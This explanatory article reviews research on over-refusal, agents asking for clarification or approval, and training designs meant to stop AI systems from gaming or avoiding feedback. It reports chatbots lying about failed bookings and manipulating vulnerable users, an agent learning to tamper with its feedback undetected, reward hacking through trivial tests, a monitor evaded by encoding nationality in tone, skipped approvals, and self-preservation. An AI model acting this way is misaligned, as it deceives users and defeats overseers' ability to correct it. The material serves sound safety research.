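Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request, often because it sounds dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models on 5,914 benign prompts from public over-refusal tests. It describes the classic tests as close to saturated, which implies that models now answer nearly everything in them. These prompts have been public for some time, so developers may have tuned their models on them or on similar ones.

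Refusal rates also depend on what researchers count as a refusal. That study counted a response only if two judges from different model families agreed it was a refusal, and recorded blocks by a provider's safety filter separately. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, counts those blocks as refusals. Users would probably agree with *RefusalBench*, since they get no answer either way.

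A model that answers every prompt also has a low refusal rate. The biology benchmark includes 15 more prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and its paper argues that refusal rates alone misrank models. An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), tests whether models answer from documents only when the documents support an answer. It reports false refusals separately from failures to refuse.

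Evasion is harder to count than refusal, because an evasive answer such as "consult a professional" may contain no refusal phrase. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. The biology benchmark searches the first 600 characters of responses to its 15 control prompts for strong refusal phrases, which could miss a polite evasion. The evidence that blunt over-refusal has declined is therefore better than the evidence about vague answers.

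Declining to answer can still be useful if the response states what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a model for declining unanswerable questions and for correctly explaining the problem, whereas an evasive chatbot gets a good score without explaining anything. During training, the model declined more of the unanswerable questions, gave better explanations, and became more accurate on answerable ones.

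### Chatbots that learn whom to please

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied training a chatbot on ratings from its users, who were played by other language models. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The 28 scenarios covered therapy-like conversations, ticket bookings, advice about a risky action, and political questions. In each round, the researchers kept only the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings, as if users gave feedback only when a conversation had gone especially well or badly. They then trained the chatbot to make its responses in the highest-rated conversations more likely and those in the lowest-rated ones less likely.

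Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking scenarios, the chatbot tried to buy a ticket, and its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned not to. It might claim that the booking had succeeded, continue as if it had never tried, or ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The last response comes closest to avoiding feedback, because a user who abandons the trip has no reason to complain about the booking.

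The therapy scenarios had two groups of users. "Gameable" users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as drinking or theft, and the others did not. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. For one pair of profiles that differed only in character traits, the chatbot gave different advice.

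Even a small minority of gameable users is enough to reward a chatbot for treating them differently. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable, and that encouragement scores +1 with them and −1 with everyone else, while honest advice scores the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone honest advice averages 0.96, and one that gives each group the response it rewards averages 1. The overall gain is only 0.04, but the gain on each gameable user is 2 points. In the optimal-policy formula, the policy's behaviour on a prompt depends on the scores of responses to that prompt, however rare the prompt is, though rarity can make the behaviour slower to learn.

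The profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues report that the result still held when the profiles omitted these traits, so the chatbot could use other cues. A real product's memory of past conversations might provide such cues. Paid raters usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a policy trained on their ratings can only learn what works on raters in general.

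Two attempted remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenarios, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, and the filter often missed this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

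The experiment is good evidence that rewards from gameable users can produce this behaviour, but it can't show how often it would happen with real users, because nobody knows how many people would rate a chatbot the way the gameable ones did. The researchers acknowledge that the advice scenarios were also unrealistic, because users who took the risky action had a good experience. Conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was too unstable to test whether they lead to more manipulation. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

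The researchers did not test real users, because this would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with human raters as added support, but others later found faults in its training code, which weakens that support. The GPT-4o rollback, in which real thumbs-up data probably played a part, is more relevant.

### Whether agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for missing information or guess it, using 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, three to five essential details are missing or unclear, such as how short a racing car's pit stop must be to count as "quick". Many of these gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies a missing detail only if the question is specifically about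 it.

The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of the gaps it successfully asked about.

| Model | Database tasks solved: all details given, agent must ask | Gaps asked about | Programming tasks solved: all details given, agent must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0%, 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3%, 2.0% | 23.5% |
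| GPT-5.4 | 86.0%, 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3%, 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7%, 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7%, 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7%, 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1%, 9.4% | 34.6% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the agents seem to ask less often than they did, because solving a task required every missing detail. An agent with an independent 80% chance of asking about each gap would ask about all four gaps in a typical task only 41% of the time. The last column of each pair is a better measure, but it still shows every agent missing most of the gaps in the programming tasks.

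The test didn't penalise these agents for asking questions, so a penalty can't explain why they asked so few. The GPT models mostly failed to detect that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes detected it, and in 45% of one category of its failures on database tasks, it wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues blame training that rewards finished tasks and satisfied raters without penalising a confident solution to the wrong problem. That is plausible, but the test compared finished models and didn't vary their training.

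A 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and solved more tasks after training with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. Models therefore ask too few questions at least partly because of what training rewards.

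### When questions have a price

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a task in which each question a model asks lowers its score. A simulated shopper refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the model must name the right one. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and loses 0.1 for each question, with at most three questions allowed. With two possible jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the jacket and then answering earns 0.9, so not asking is an error.

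Reinforcement learning on this reward still did not reliably produce the right number of questions. The researchers got more consistent results by keeping the language model fixed and training a small separate component to choose between its proposed question and its proposed answer. One difficulty may be that the model gets no reward for asking a question until it gives its final answer. Two thirds of the original training conversations also needed no question, and fewer than 2% needed three.

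*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training can discourage questions. One model trained with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones, who might end the conversation early. Both models then chose how many questions to ask patient users. The model trained with patient users got 1.86 fewer answers than with a fixed number of questions, and the one trained with impatient users got 4.78 fewer. Training improved the first model's results by 57.7 points and the second's by only 50.9.

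The second model had learned to ask less from users who might leave, and it did the same with users who would have stayed. This caution didn't clearly help with impatient users either, since the model gained 44.9 points with them, compared with 49.2 for the other model. This looks like a learned habit of avoiding interaction. However, the simulated users supplied information rather than judging the model's work, so the result doesn't show that models learn to avoid criticism in the same way.

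Asking fewer questions can also be an improvement. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), training reduced an agent's requests for clarification from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, and the remaining questions were more targeted. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent ask more when a request is ambiguous or a mistake would be serious, and less when the user is busy.

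Without further training, models can adjust to how much their questions burden people. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the person answering its questions was either a supervisor or an executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The agent completed 64.9% of the task checkpoints with the supervisor and about 56% with the executive, but each question to the executive helped more. The agent was following instructions in both cases, and the person who wrote them had accepted the lower completion rate.

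### Approval before acting

When an agent asks for approval rather than information, the answer may be "no", so an agent whose reward depends on finishing the task could gain by not asking. In many products, though, the model doesn't choose whether to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools such as Claude Code in which users set rules for which actions go ahead, which need approval and which the software blocks. An agent would have to get around the software to avoid these checks.

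A model can avoid human review more easily when the review depends on its cooperation, such as when it must ask for approval before acting. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) includes test scenarios in which a task is urgent and the person responsible hasn't replied. The agent fails if it treats silence as consent, records an approval that nobody gave, or acts before confirmation arrives. It passes if it waits, recommends an action or asks again. A failure would show that an agent can bypass approval, but not why it does so. To show that training caused the behavior, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents, penalizing only some of them when a request for approval is rejected, and then compare how often they asked.

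### Models with information about their training

Casper and colleagues report that some chatbots trained with RLHF have expressed a wish not to be shut down. This is weak evidence of resistance to feedback, because a model may be repeating something people write about AI. Researchers have also found that some models with information about their training sometimes act to prevent it from changing them, but these findings do not establish that a reward for avoiding feedback caused the behaviour. The idea that ordinary training on human ratings would teach a model to foresee and block later corrections remains theoretical.

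In Williams and colleagues' experiments, training clearly caused the harmful behaviour. When the researchers asked one of the trained chatbots to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly planning to manipulate them. The chatbot was rationalising behaviour that had earned good ratings, and its reasoning showed no sign that it was trying to protect itself from further training. It could still have had that motive, because written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

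## Training designs that remove the gain from avoidance

Developers can try to detect and penalise avoidance, but training then rewards any avoidance the detector misses. Several training methods instead change which behaviour gets credit for a rating, so that an agent gains less by influencing its feedback. Each method relies on an assumption about the feedback, and most reduce performance somewhat.

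### Rating a separate action

When a rater judges the action an agent has just taken, an action that distorts the rating also benefits from the distortion. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by drawing two actions independently from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one of them, and the rater judges the other, $k$, which they call the query. The policy's parameters $\theta$ then change by

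$$\eta\,\hat r\;\frac{\partial \ln \pi(k \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat r$ is the rating the algorithm receives, including any distortion. A high rating makes the query more probable, not the action that the agent carried out. The rater is supposed to account for an action's long-term consequences, so the algorithm gives no credit for later ratings.

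Suppose an agent can report a failed job, which the rater would score −1, or hide it, which the rater would score −2. Hiding the job also blanks the rating for that step, which then counts as 0. If the rater judges the action the agent took, hiding scores 0 and reporting scores −1, so training favours hiding. Now suppose the agent chooses each action half the time, and the algorithm picks which action to ask the rater about independently of the agent's choice. Half of the ratings for each action are then blank, so hiding averages −1 and reporting −0.5, and training favours reporting. This requires the rater to consider hiding worse than reporting, but not to notice when the agent hides a job.

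Uesato and colleagues' proof covers a different distortion, in which the agent's action adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Because that amount doesn't depend on the query, it cancels out and leaves the average update unchanged.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

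| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
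| Ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback that can't be altered | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched it. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval and ignoring later ratings, which cut tampering to 18% without decoupling. Those agents moved blocks they came across on the way to an apple, but did not seek them out. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so a human rater might not do as well. Comparing 18% with 6% is fairer than comparing either with ordinary training, because both agents had the same simulated rater.

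Penalties can be unreliable because an agent can learn to evade the detector. When the researchers tested the detector on an ordinary agent that had not been used to train it, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms need too much data. Training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Raters may also find it harder to judge an action that the agent didn't take, because they have to imagine what would have followed. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about distortion too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the ratings that those same actions receive. For example, a chatbot that convinces users that flattery is good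 for them would raise the rating of flattery even when the algorithm chooses the action to be rated separately from the action the chatbot takes.

### Rating steps instead of outcomes

An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction can gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) argue that rating each action separately removes this gain. An action that changes a user's preferences may raise later ratings, but it gets no credit for the increase.

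Their experiment did not test this argument, because it used school maths problems, which gave the model no opportunity to influence its feedback. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model either to reach correct final answers or to imitate complete worked solutions. The share of wrong final answers was similar, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. Among solutions with a correct answer, 19.8% contained a wrong step when the model was trained on answers, compared with 11.4% when it was trained on worked solutions. These last two figures are uncertain. Depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake, the first ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%.

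Rating outcomes also worked better in mathematics than it might elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other areas, bad behaviour such as manipulation may improve the outcome that raters see.

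Step-by-step feedback requires people who understand the steps, and it takes them more work, since a worked solution contains hundreds of tokens and a final answer contains one to four. It also doesn't remove the incentive to tamper if the training algorithm adds the ratings together, because an early step still gets credit for raising the ratings of later steps.

### Credit for foresight instead of results

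Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine ratings of single steps with an algorithm that ignores later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each situation $s$, training favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base the forecast on what actually happens next.

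Suppose that switching off a log lowers an agent's immediate reward by 0.1 and raises its later ratings by 1 in total. Ordinary reinforcement learning assigns the action a value of 0.9. MONA assigns it −0.1 plus the overseer's forecast of its usefulness, which is zero if the overseer sees no use in switching off the log. The overseer doesn't have to know that the log affects the ratings.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input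 unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent had a higher training reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, thorough tests.

In another environment, the same kind of model summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA reached roughly this score. The ordinary agent exceeded it by describing English applicants in a more negative tone than Welsh ones, which the monitor didn't catch. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary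 agent's decisions got much worse, while MONA's score hardly changed.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both in and collect the reward twice. MONA agents pushed in one box, while agents that optimised over enough future steps learned to block the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that initially always blocked the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the published difference between MONA and ordinary PPO and adds ways for a model to learn the approval signal.

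These results are good evidence that removing credit for later rewards prevents tricks that take several steps. The evidence from language models comes only from two-step tasks, which the researchers designed so that such tricks would increase reward.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. A developer can recover some performance by letting the algorithm look a few steps ahead, but this also makes multi-step tricks more likely.

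MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. The programming agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output, and a chatbot could still flatter the user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

The problem returned when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a separate, fixed model made the decision from the agent's summary, and its score was used as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the fixed model.

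Farquhar and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer forecasts to hindsight ratings. Hindsight ratings did reduce false claims by the simulated shopping assistants, but the two findings are compatible, because showing raters the outcome can expose a false claim about a television while also rewarding any hidden influence that improves the outcome they see. A developer has to decide which problem is more likely in a given task.

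### Interruptions that don't distort learning

An agent may also avoid a supervisor because interruptions reduce its reward. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proposed that agents should neither seek nor avoid interruptions, a property they called safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes their scheme, in which the supervisor presses a button and a separate interruption policy takes over with a probability that rises towards 100% during training. If that probability were 90%, an agent whose supervisor always presses the button in a corridor would still get through one time in ten and could learn what lies at the end. The agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions.

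Q-learning, which ignores interventions when it values an action, has this property if it explores enough. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that Sarsa and policy-gradient methods lack it, although a simple change sometimes provides it. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, is a policy-gradient method, so it lacks this guarantee. The result for Q-learning also assumes that the interruption overrides the agent's actions, and may not hold if the interruption traps the agent in place.

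The scheme requires some early interruptions to fail, which is a serious drawback if the supervisor is trying to prevent an accident. It also makes the agent ignore what an interruption might mean, so if the original reward was wrong, the agent still learns the best policy under that reward.

### When correction is worth something to the agent

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead consider a robot that treats an interruption as information. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can take an action of uncertain value $U$ immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

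$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[h(U)\,U\big] - \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big\}$$

where $h(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$.

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10 to the human, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that it is worth 10. Acting immediately is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving its off switch working. The next table also shows the results when the robot is more confident, or when the human decides wrongly 10% of the time.

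| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, a robot that expects the action to be good should wait only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong. At 95% confidence, the robot expects to be wrong 5% of the time, so it bypasses a human who errs 10% of the time. If its confidence should have been 70%, acting is worth 4 points on average and waiting is worth 6, so the human loses 2 points. The robot makes this mistake even though its only goal is to benefit the human.

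A robot is sometimes right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. A designer can't solve overconfidence by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because that would make it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

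The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If there are other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can sometimes do better by not asking, even when the human is perfectly rational. In its example, the human knows which version of an operating system a computer runs, while the assistant knows which version some code works on. The human therefore has to approve or reject the code without knowing whether it is compatible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human as sending the robot signals about their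 preferences.

These results are hard to apply to RLHF because a standard reward model doesn't measure uncertainty. Even adding uncertainty wouldn't change the behaviour of an agent that couldn't learn more, because the agent would act on the average of the rewards it considers possible. Uesato and colleagues also point out that it is difficult to get accurate uncertainty estimates from neural networks, and that decoupled approval doesn't need them.

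### Choosing what to rate and how to score it

Developers can remove some of the gain from avoidance without a new algorithm. For example, they can choose at random which jobs raters see, using a record that the agent can't edit. The agent then can't inflate its success rate by handing in only the easy jobs. Random selection doesn't help if the record hides the failure, as a blank report does.

A developer may want raters to check risky jobs more often than routine ones. If raters check 50% of risky jobs and 10% of routine ones, training should count each risky rating twice and each routine rating ten times. Otherwise, risky jobs get five times too much weight relative to routine ones. In the apple experiment, tampering under decoupled Q-learning rose from 12% to 19% without a similar correction for how often the algorithm queried each action.

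The developer also has to decide how to score silence. In the small example, where good work earned 1 and bad work −1, unrated work counted as 0, so avoidance paid if less than half the work was good. If unrated work earns $s$ instead and the work is good with probability $q$, avoidance pays when

$$2q - 1 < s$$

With $s = -0.5$, avoidance raises the agent's expected score only if less than 25% of its work is good, and with $s = -1$ it never does. But a low score for silence also penalises good work when the rater is away, and may teach the agent to pester people for ratings. A better design gives the low score only when the agent could have handed in its work and didn't. When the rater is responsible for the silence, the developer can leave the job out of training or score it with a reward model, if the model's predictions are accurate enough.

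Declining to answer is different from hiding work, and can be useful. Uesato and colleagues' maths system withheld the 30% of answers that its reward model scored lowest, which cut the error rate among the answers it gave from 14.1% to 2.7%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 1.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 85.9% to 68.1%. The researchers set the share of withheld answers themselves, so the model could not earn reward by declining more often.

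Rewards for questions need a similar balance. Trinh and colleagues give a reward of 0.3 for a useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for a useless one, so asking raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being useful, since the break-even point is where $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.1 \times 0.75$. Raising the penalty to 0.3 would move the threshold to 50%. Rewarding every question, useful or not, would encourage pointless ones.

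Requests for approval are harder to reward, because a refusal can prevent the agent from finishing its task. Suppose finishing earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and the supervisor refuses 30% of requests. Asking earns 0.7 on average, while acting without approval earns 1. Giving refused requests the full point removes this difference, but the agent may then propose things it expects the supervisor to refuse, because a refusal saves it the work. A developer could instead apply MONA's approach and have a rater score the decision to ask before anyone knows the answer. If training gives that decision no credit for later rewards, a sensible request earns the same whether the supervisor approves it or not.
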